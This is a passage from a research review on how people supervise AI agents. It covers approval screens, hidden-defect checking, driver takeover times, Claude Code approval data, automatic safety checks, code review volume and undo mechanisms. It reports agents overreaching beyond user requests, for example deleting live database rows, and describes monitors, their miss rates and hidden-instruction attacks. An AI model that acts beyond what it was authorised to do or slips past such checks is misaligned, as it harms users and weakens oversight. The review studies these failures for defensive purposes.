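The values of *d*′ were calculated from the pooled percentages and ignore differences between reviewers. They suggest that the fuller screens made reviewers better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones, as well as more cautious. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain, because the 95 percent interval for its effect ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals than with the log to 3.8 points more. When the violation depended on links across several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

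Even with the best screen, reviewers let nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests through. Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitoring software behind that screen without reviewers. It detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations. When it blocked actions automatically, one agent carried out 5.0 percent of unsafe effects, down from 43.3 percent. This supports automatic limits, although the cases differed from those in the human experiment and the software needs a clear policy to enforce.

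In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared approving each action with setting rules in advance. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent that attempted 18 actions over a simulated day, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, another relied on an AI model to review them, and a third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

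The group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that had to approve each action (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points less than automated review. This is evidence for an approval step, at least over a short session. But participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the agent kept asking them for permission. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. A "never" rule would have blocked such actions without anyone noticing them.

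Rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. They did not reliably save time, because people also had to set them up. Yan compared three complete designs, so the experiment cannot show why the group with rules approved so much. Some participants may also have judged an unrequested action useful.

### Checking work that looks finished

Reviewers often check an agent's work without checking the part that is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and passed those checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

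Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results, or 39 percent. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond what the task required. The researchers traced where this checking broke down:

- In 40 cases, participants examined a risk that was relevant to the task.
- In 35 of these, they produced evidence that exposed the defect.
- In 30, they understood what the evidence meant.
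- In 26, they fixed the defect. They fixed two more without a targeted check.

For example, one program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. An audit that counted tests would give similar credit to a participant who reran the example and one who entered the charge and refund.

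Confidence was a poor guide to success. Participants who missed a defect rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Success also rose with programming skill, from 17 percent among beginners to 57 percent among advanced programmers, though those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

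Feedback may have helped too. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and their success rate rose from 28 percent on those tasks to 51 percent on the next three. They did not check more often, but they targeted their checks better. Practice could also explain some of the improvement. Visible failures seemed to make people more alert only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is suggestive at most.

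Better displays can speed up checking without making it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, participants working with the agent got 10 of 12 attempts wrong when comparing the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. In another task, one participant trusted a log that listed three items in a shopping basket, although the browser showed two.

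In the last study, a new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster (*g* = −0.65 for time) but had no meaningful effect on accuracy (*g* = 0.18). When participants missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right if they had used the new display (*g* = 0.85). The study had 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy, but it shows why a firm should not judge a review screen by speed or staff confidence.

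### How quickly people take over

Someone who notices a problem may still act too late. In 2018, a self-driving test car in the United States killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. At 60 kilometres per hour, a car travels just over three metres in that time.

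Takeover studies test how much warning drivers need. In a typical study, a participant sits in a driving simulator, often reading or using a phone, while the car drives itself. The car then issues a takeover request, for instance because a crashed vehicle blocks the lane. Researchers measure how long the participant takes to brake, steer or otherwise resume control, and how well the participant then drives. Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Drivers with less time reacted sooner, but generally less well.

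Drivers can react quickly and still take over unsafely. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over from automated driving. They took longer if they were holding a device or looking at another task. They responded faster if the situation was urgent, if the alert included sound or vibration, or if they had already taken over earlier in the same experiment.

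The average time drivers take to resume control is a poor basis for a design, because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. In a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017), 26 people took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. Some may have taken longer because they had the time. Even so, a system that allows every driver three seconds would require many people to respond faster than they do without urgency.

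### Controllability classes and pass tests

The car industry also uses the word "controllability", but for something different from the ISO/IEC property of a system. In ISO 26262, the international standard on the functional safety of vehicle electronics, it means the ability of the people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time. If a fault suddenly makes the steering pull to one side, for example, engineers estimate how many drivers could still keep the car under control. The standard has four classes. C0 covers situations that are controllable in general, and an annex gives approximate shares for the other three:

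| Class | Drivers who can avoid harm | Successes needed in a row to show the minimum share |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | At least 99% | 299 |
| C2, normally controllable | 90 to 99% | 29 |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | None |

The classes affect how carefully manufacturers have to build the vehicle. Engineers combine controllability with the severity of the possible harm and how often the driving situation occurs. A fault that could kill people in an everyday situation falls under the strictest of four safety levels in class C3, but two levels lower in C1. Overestimating drivers therefore weakens the requirements on the vehicle. A rule that relaxed technical safeguards for AI agents because a person was watching would have the same effect if it overestimated that person, so it would need evidence of what they can do.

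The last column of the table comes from a simple calculation. Suppose that 20 drivers each face the fault once and all succeed. If only 85 percent of drivers in general could succeed, the chance of this result would be 0.85²⁰, or about 0.039. That is below 5 percent, the usual threshold, so the test supports a controllability of at least 85 percent. To support a share *p* without any failures, testers need *n* successes such that

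*p*ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Showing that at least 95 percent of people would succeed requires 59 successes out of 59. Under the annex to ISO 26262, 20 out of 20 counts as reasonable evidence for class C2, although that class begins at 90 percent and would strictly require 29 out of 29. Testing for 99 percent may take an impractical number of people, according to the annex.

A small test can also reject a good design. If 95 percent of drivers can control the fault, all 20 drivers in a test will succeed only 36 percent of the time. Testers can allow for one failure by using a larger group, since 29 successes out of 30 also support a success rate of 85 percent. They have to choose the group size beforehand, because adding drivers after each failure until the numbers look good would invalidate the result.

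A firm could run the same test on people who supervise its AI agents. It might stage a runaway deletion for 20 supervisors and count how many stop the agent within a minute. Each supervisor should face the drill only once, without warning, because twenty successes by one well-prepared supervisor would be weak evidence about the rest of the staff.

### When the driver does not respond

Regulators have also planned for drivers who don't take over. UN Regulation No. 157 regulates automated lane keeping systems, which can steer, brake and accelerate without the driver's constant attention. When such a system can no longer continue, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to resume control. It keeps driving in the meantime and must intensify the warning within four seconds.

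If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the demand. It switches on the hazard lights and slows down, generally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared, until it stops or the driver takes over. After a severe fault, the manoeuvre may begin immediately. If the system can anticipate an event, such as the end of a motorway, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop beforehand without the driver's help.

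At 60 kilometres per hour, the original speed limit for these systems, a car travels 167 metres in ten seconds and needs another 35 metres to stop when braking at that rate. At 130 kilometres per hour, which later amendments allow, the total is about 520 metres. Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' review, but the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took longer, and the automatic manoeuvre protects such a driver as well.

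The regulation thus combines a human role with a design that does not depend on it. An agent that waits for an answer before deleting a record already has a similar fallback, because the record stays in place if nobody responds. An agent that keeps working while it waits for a supervisor to respond to an alert has no such fallback, so its developers would have to specify a time limit and a safe state to enter when the limit expires, and then test that fallback.

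### What laboratory tasks leave out

Errors are far more common in most experiments than they would be in a useful product. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were unsafe, as were 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's. If 1 percent of requests were unsafe and reviewers using the best of Hossain and colleagues' screens performed as they did in the experiment, only about 5 percent of their objections would be right. They would probably do worse, because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching images for a target missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did.

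Long shifts add to the problem. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, people watched a pointer for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps, and their detection rate fell within the first half hour. Sessions in Hossain and colleagues' study lasted only about 20 minutes.

Workload can also cancel out the benefit of a better screen. The volunteers took a median of 33 seconds per decision with the screen that states the consequence. At that rate, a clerk with 600 proposals a day would need about five and a half hours, compared with less than three using the short description. The volunteers also rated the fuller screen as much more demanding. If a firm introduced it without adding staff, reviewers might stop reading the extra information.

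Laboratory experiments can also understate how well people perform. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort. At work, people may know their customers, ask a colleague or take a day to decide. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* criticises much of the experimental research for relying on artificial verification tasks and indirect measures of performance.

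*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three real X-ray experiments run by one person and a team of AI agents. A lead agent directed the other agents, and the person detected 12 percent of those agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26 percent in the third. Agents often found problems through code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. These percentages do not show how many errors the person would have missed working alone, because another agent may have caught an error first.

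## Records of how people approve and interrupt AI agents in use

Companies that run AI agents can see which actions users approve in ordinary work, when they interrupt the agent, and how long they let it run. Usage records cover far more people than any experiment. But usually nobody knows which of the recorded outputs were wrong, whereas researchers running an experiment do.

Most of the published figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user's permission before it changed a file or ran a command. Users could also let it act without asking by switching to full auto-approval. The same product could therefore have a human in the loop, or on the loop if the user kept watching under auto-approval.

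### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyses millions of interactions from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but on the API it could see only single tool calls, such as one database query, and it sampled 998,481 of them. For privacy reasons, staff could not inspect the underlying data, so a Claude model judged such things as how complex a task was and whether a person was involved.

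In Claude Code, experienced users approved fewer actions individually but interrupted more often:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain it. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a software analytics company, later reported that the longest 0.1 percent of runs lasted more than an hour, though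 its figures may not be comparable with Anthropic's.

Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it asked more often than users interrupted it. In 35 percent of the stops that Anthropic classified, the agent offered a choice between approaches, and in 11 percent it asked for approval or confirmation. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments. An agent would have no reason to ask if, for example, it were confident that two different customers were the same one.

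Users mostly interrupted Claude for ordinary reasons. In 32 percent of interruptions they supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had enough help, or wanted to do the next step themselves. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the interruption rate does not measure how many harmful actions users stopped.

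On the public API, 73 percent of tool calls appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, because Claude sometimes judged that a person was involved when none was. How well rollback compares with approval depends on the share of *harmful* actions that are reversible, which could be much lower than the 99.2 percent for all tool calls.

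### Have experienced users stopped overseeing?

Anthropic thinks that auto-approval rises because people who are used to an agent move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. The rise could also mean that they stop overseeing the agent. Anthropic's main evidence for its view is that interruptions rise too, from 5 to 9 turns in a hundred. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users do not intervene much more often, which also fits those figures.

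Anthropic plots interruptions by users' experience, not by approval setting, so the extra interruptions need not come from the people who auto-approve. If experienced users auto-approved 40 percent of their turns and never interrupted those, but interrupted 15 percent of the rest, their average would still be 9 percent. This extreme case is probably not what happened, but the published averages do not rule it out.

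Interruptions may also replace refusals, because a user who auto-approves actions can't stop the agent by refusing one and has to interrupt it instead. Total interventions could therefore fall while interruptions rise. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff might have intervened less because Claude needed less help, or because they were paying less attention.

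The experienced users were also an unusual group. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February averaged about five a day. Anthropic acknowledges that such users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push newcomers towards approving each action. It adds that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. Lawyers cannot test a contract drafted by an agent in the same way.

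Records of approvals and interruptions do not measure an agent's influence on its user's judgment. In a randomised trial reported in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86 percent of the time.

### What a 93 percent approval rate means

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93 percent of permission requests. By August, the company's figure was 97 percent. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through without reading. Anthropic may be right, but the acceptance rate alone doesn't prove it, as with the police officers who usually followed VioGén.

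Suppose two users each receive 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. One reads carefully and refuses 9 of the harmful requests, along with 21 harmless ones that she finds unnecessary. The other refuses 30 at random and will usually let all 10 harmful ones through. Both approve 97 percent of the requests.

More generally, if *b* is the share of requests that are harmful, and *H* and *F* are the shares of harmful and harmless requests that the user refuses, then

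approval rate = 1 − *bH* − (1 − *b*)*F*.

When *b* is small, the approval rate is close to 1 − *F* whatever the value of *H*, so it mostly measures how people treat harmless requests. An employer who wants to know whether the approval step works needs *H*, the rate at which people refuse bad requests.

Harmful requests are probably rare. Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, says that Anthropic's automatic checks screened more than a billion decisions by its internal agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. If users faced harmful requests at that rate, a perfect reviewer would approve more than 99.99 percent of all requests. But as KultureGeek's *Claude dirige déjà 26 % de la recherche d'Anthropic* points out, the block rate also depends on what the filter can recognise, so it isn't a reliable estimate of *b*, the share of requests that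 are harmful.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Users may read plans more carefully, or they may find more in them to disagree with. In either case, rejecting a plan changes what the agent does next.

The approval rate covers only requests that reached the user, and many never did. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62 percent of users had either used that setting or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

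### Automatic screening compared with human approval

Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces most permission requests with a check by another AI model, which blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its paid plans in August 2026, after comparing it with human approval in an experiment that measured *H* directly.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6 percent). An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

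Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which makes it possible to work out all four combinations:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. If the testers' errors had been independent of the check's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, rather than six. Those commands were apparently harder for people to spot too, so multiplying the two miss rates would overstate the benefit of combining the check with the testers' review.

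Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Ordinary users refuse 3 percent of all requests. If the testers refused harmless requests at that same rate, by the end they could barely tell dangerous commands from routine ones. Confirming this would require the testers' refusal rate for harmless requests, which Anthropic's article does not give.

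As in many laboratory studies, the testers had little to lose, and programmers may be more careful with their own databases. But programmers may also face hundreds of requests a day, and real dangers can be less obvious than a command chosen to be clearly dangerous. The experiment is good evidence that routine approval works badly, but the 13.6 percent figure could differ in other settings.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with automatic screening in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the manual sessions and 2.4 percent of the automatically screened ones. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own setting. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes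 to live systems, so the manual sessions may have included more opportunities for serious harm. The figures also exclude unflagged sessions.

Anthropic was more cautious in its March article. In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, the check missed 17 percent. Because the sample was small, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 9 to 30 percent. Some of the 52 were included because an employee had refused them, so people had already caught those. The check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic described it as a big improvement on having no checks but "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

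The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe. But he notes that the remaining 11 percent is still a risk, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. An outside firm that Anthropic hired had found that none of 720 such attacks succeeded. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Safety engineers also put that measure first in their usual order of precedence.

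### When output doubles and reverts stay flat

People also review an agent's finished work. In software companies, a programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before merging it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

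Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of the increase reflects company-wide trends, and He and colleagues' main estimate of AI's effect is a factor of 1.46. Over the study period, review changed more than output did:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
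| An automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold. Out of every 100 earlier pull requests, 11 got no human review, compared with 99 out of 310 later, about nine times as many. Reviews with a written comment rose from 39 to 65, so people were reviewing more code but a much smaller share of it. AI-written code was about as likely to get a human review as other code by the same author in the same month.

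Despite this, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change declined slightly. The merge rate fell from 91 to 85 percent, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. This rate is weak evidence of quality, because more lenient review also raises it.

A flat revert rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because programmers would have had to undo much of the new code if large amounts of it had visibly broken the product. But the rate depends on both how many changes are faulty and how many of those faults programmers notice and revert. For example, if 4 in 100 changes were faulty before and programmers reverted half of them, the rate was 2 percent. If 8 in 100 are faulty now and they revert a quarter, the rate is still 2 percent. The share of faults reverted could fall if fewer people read the code, because fewer would then know it well enough to notice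 a fault.

Programmers can also repair a fault without reverting the change. Researchers estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the additional fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. Programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is mildly reassuring. The researchers had no direct data on defects, outages or how hard the code will be to maintain, and they say they cannot rule out harm to quality.

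Even if quality held steady, the reason would be unclear. Automated reviews may have caught the faults that people used to catch, or human reviewers may never have caught many. Planting known faults in a sample of pull requests would show how many each kind of review catches.

Studies of open-source projects give mixed results on how closely people review AI-assisted code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that it depended more on who submitted the code than on whether they used AI. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to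 Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on average than human ones, although programmers merged them faster.

Some projects seem to decide what to review based on risk. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, in projects that merge some changes without review, 69 percent of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25 percent of their bug fixes. This fits Anthropic's view that people redirect their oversight, though the finding concerns finished code rather than live supervision.

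### Anthropic's case against mandatory approval

In its February study, Anthropic concluded that it is too early for rules to prescribe particular forms of oversight. It argued that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that rules should instead focus on whether people can effectively monitor the agent and intervene. Article 14 of the EU AI Act already leaves the form of oversight mostly open, so the argument applies mainly to stricter rules that lawmakers might adopt later.

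The February data do not establish the claim about safety, because they don't compare how much harm occurred with and without approval. The August experiment is more relevant, and it found a small benefit from approval. A reviewer who stops one dangerous command in seven helps when an agent has no other protection, but adds very little once the automatic check is in place.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and it commissioned the comparison that its own product won. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's announcement of automatic screening, says that frequent approval requests prevent users from starting a large task and walking away. Anthropic says that business customers who use the feature produce about 25 percent more pull requests. More work for the agent can also mean more revenue for Anthropic. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude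 Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

The conclusion may still be right despite these concerns. Anthropic published the 17 percent miss rate along with the more favorable figures. Mitchell and colleagues, who want more human involvement, also expect repeated requests to wear reviewers down. But outsiders cannot repeat the analysis of usage records without access to the data, so the experiment with planted commands most needs independent replication.

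Anthropic's alternative would also need a test, because staff who have an interrupt key may not press it in time. An inspector could stage the same harmless imitation of a dangerous action under both arrangements, and record how many people refuse it when the agent asks for approval and how many interrupt it when the agent does not ask.

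## Engineering tests of undo and rollback

In the earlier comparison, rollback leaves fewer harmful actions in place than approval if *rn* is greater than *c*. That formula assumes every restore works. Researchers have begun to test whether restores work for AI agents, mostly on small files and databases made for the purpose. These tests can show how restores fail, but not how often they would fail in a firm.

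### Common undo mechanisms

Agents mostly rely on undo mechanisms that programmers already used for other software. These mechanisms differ in how long after a mistake they still work.

With an isolated working copy, the records agent merges and deletes entries in a duplicate and never touches the live database. The firm can throw the duplicate away if the result is bad, but somebody has to transfer a good result to the live database, which other staff may have changed in the meantime. The isolation also has to cover every tool, because an agent working on a copy of the database can still send real letters if it has access to the real mailing software.

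A staged commit makes the transfer a separate step. The agent writes its proposed changes to a holding area, and the system applies, or commits, them to the live data only after software or a person has checked them. Cancelling before the commit takes almost no work. The one-hour hold in version B is a staged commit that goes ahead automatically when the hour is up.

A database groups related changes into a transaction and writes them to a transaction log before it alters the data. If the power fails halfway through a merge, the database uses the log to reverse the unfinished steps. After the commit, this kind of rollback is no longer possible, so someone has to write the old values back in a new transaction, and other people may already have relied on the new ones. A firm that keeps its logs can also load an old backup and replay the logged changes up to the moment before the mistake.

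A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state at one moment, which can include its conversation and plan as well as its files. Loading a checkpoint discards all later state, so a restored agent may send a letter twice because it has lost the record of sending it the first time. Zhang and Liu therefore keep the list of attempted actions where a restore won't overwrite it.

With delayed deletion, deleting a record only hides it and sets a date for erasing it. Until that date, anyone with the right permission can restore it. This doesn't help if the agent overwrites an address instead of deleting it, or if the agent can also erase hidden records early. Data-protection law may limit how long the firm can keep hidden records.

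Compensating actions are the last resort, for changes that have already taken effect outside the system. Software for long tasks can pair each step with an action that compensates for it. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but then can't get a conference ticket, the software cancels the hotel, then the flight, and pays any fees. These cancellations can also fail, for example if the deadline has passed.

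### The agent's own state and the outside world

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide an agent's state into two parts. The epistemic state is what the agent has read and concluded. Software can always cut it back by deleting the conversation after a chosen point. The world state consists of the changes the agent has made outside itself, and whether anyone can undo those depends on the action. They sort actions into four classes:

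- **Idempotent:** the action changes nothing, as when the agent reads a file. (The word usually means that repeating an action has no further effect. This is also true of deleting a file, so "read-only" would be clearer.)
- **Reversible:** an exact inverse exists. The agent can delete a file it has just created.
- **Compensable:** no exact inverse exists, but a second action makes the result acceptable, such as a correction after a mistaken email.
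- **Irreversible:** compensation is impossible or prohibitively expensive, as with a settled payment or the deletion of unique data without a backup.

They apply these classes to cases where a user changes their mind while an agent is working. If an earlier action conflicts with the new instruction, the agent can ignore a read-only action and undo a reversible one with little effort. A compensable action carries a penalty that no method can avoid, and after an irreversible one, the agent cannot fully satisfy the new instruction. The proof follows from the definitions, so it provides no evidence about any particular tool. It does show that the problem lies in which actions can be undone and when the agent takes them. A more capable model still could not unsend an email, but a developer can add a cancel function or move the irreversible steps to the end of the task.

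Another result is less secure. Zhai and colleagues define a task's reversibility ratio, ρ, as the share of the agent's available tools that are read-only or reversible, and conclude that a run of *n* actions will contain on average at least (1 − ρ)*n* actions with unavoidable costs. This would follow if the agent used all its tools equally often, but an agent with three read-only tools and one payment tool, which has a ratio of 0.75, might read a hundred files for every payment.

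Their rollback rule is to find the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction, return to the point just before it, undo or compensate what came after, and continue from there. This is the cheapest choice if going back further never costs less. They tested it on three simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event, with 144 runs per method. A separate AI model scored the results from 1 to 5:

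| Response to the new instruction | Quality | Earlier actions discarded | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knew it from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,000 |
| Return to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 137,000 |
| Compensate everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 | 117,000 |
| Continue without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

Returning to the earliest conflict worked about as well as starting again and preserved much more of the earlier work. It did not save computing effort, however, because it used more tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Each new instruction contradicted the first compensable action the agent had taken, so the experiment is a poor guide to changes that conflict with several earlier actions. The tools were also simulated, so the experiment did not test situations in which a real guest had already read the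 first invitation.

### Five classes and three conditions

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use a similar classification to decide when an agent should ask for permission:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | Someone can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable result at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
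| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access rights and physical objects | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the result, as when data leaks | Never act without explicit authorisation |

For exact restoration, three conditions must hold:

1. A complete record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
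2. Whoever is responsible for the action can already write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log of old values can satisfy the first condition even if the supervisor lacks permission to edit the database. The Okafor deletion in version B fails the third condition because the daughter received a letter closing her account. But Waghmare and Sufi make an exception for incidental notifications, which could put the deletion back in R1. They acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

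Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They placed 62.1 percent in R0, 5.8 percent in R1, 3.4 percent in R2, 7.3 percent in R3 and 21.5 percent in R4. More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are in R4. This is compatible with Anthropic's estimate that 0.8 percent of tool calls appeared irreversible, because Anthropic measured how often agents called tools rather than how many tools were available.

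The labels are uncertain. AI helped draft them, and Sufi reviewed 150, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of the 148 tools he rated, 75 matched the original label, 67 received a higher class and six a lower one. Agreement was good at the extremes, where he kept the original label for 28 of 34 tools in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4. But of the 31 tools originally in R1, he left only one there and moved the rest to higher classes. A firm that let an agent use every R1 tool freely would therefore be relying on the least certain labels. The review was neither blind nor independent, so it does not show which set of labels is right.

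MCP also lets toolmakers attach hints to their tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive". When translated into the five classes, the hints differed from the labels for 118 of 481 tools. Ten tools that Waghmare and Sufi considered irreversible had hints marking them as read-only. None of the hints can mark an action as compensable.

### Does better classification mean fewer approvals?

If an agent can safely undo many of its actions, it should need to ask for approval for fewer of them. Waghmare and Sufi checked this by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from two public benchmarks. They counted where each policy would have asked for approval, but no person answered the requests.

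In the 1,209 runs without an attack, their guard would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that separates reading from writing. Saving copies of private files, so that the agent could add to them without approval, removed one request. The classification therefore didn't reduce the approval burden. Most of these runs were customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and telephone companies, and the benefit might be larger for an agent that mostly edits private files.

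The guard did better in runs with an attack. In 29 of these, Waghmare and Sufi could link the attacker's success to a particular action. The guard would have asked for approval before all 29 actions, compared with 18 for the simple rule. The entire difference came from treating web page visits as a possible way for data to leak, and when they counted such visits as ordinary reading, the guard's total also fell to 18. A request for approval helps only if somebody refuses it. If users refused as rarely as the testers in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, they would stop about four of the 29 actions.

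### When a restore erases a colleague's work

In their file tests, Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways to undo an agent's edit to a text file. The simplest restores the whole copy saved before the edit. A more cautious method does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and tries to remove only the agent's changes.

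| After the agent's edit | Whole copy | Only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else edits the file | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |

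They repeated each case with four versions of the file and got the same result every time. In the second row, restoring the whole copy reproduces the original file exactly. An inspector who deleted something, restored it and compared the result with the original would record a success, even if the restore had erased a colleague's afternoon of work. To detect such a loss, the inspector has to make an unrelated change between the deletion and the restore, then check that the change survives.

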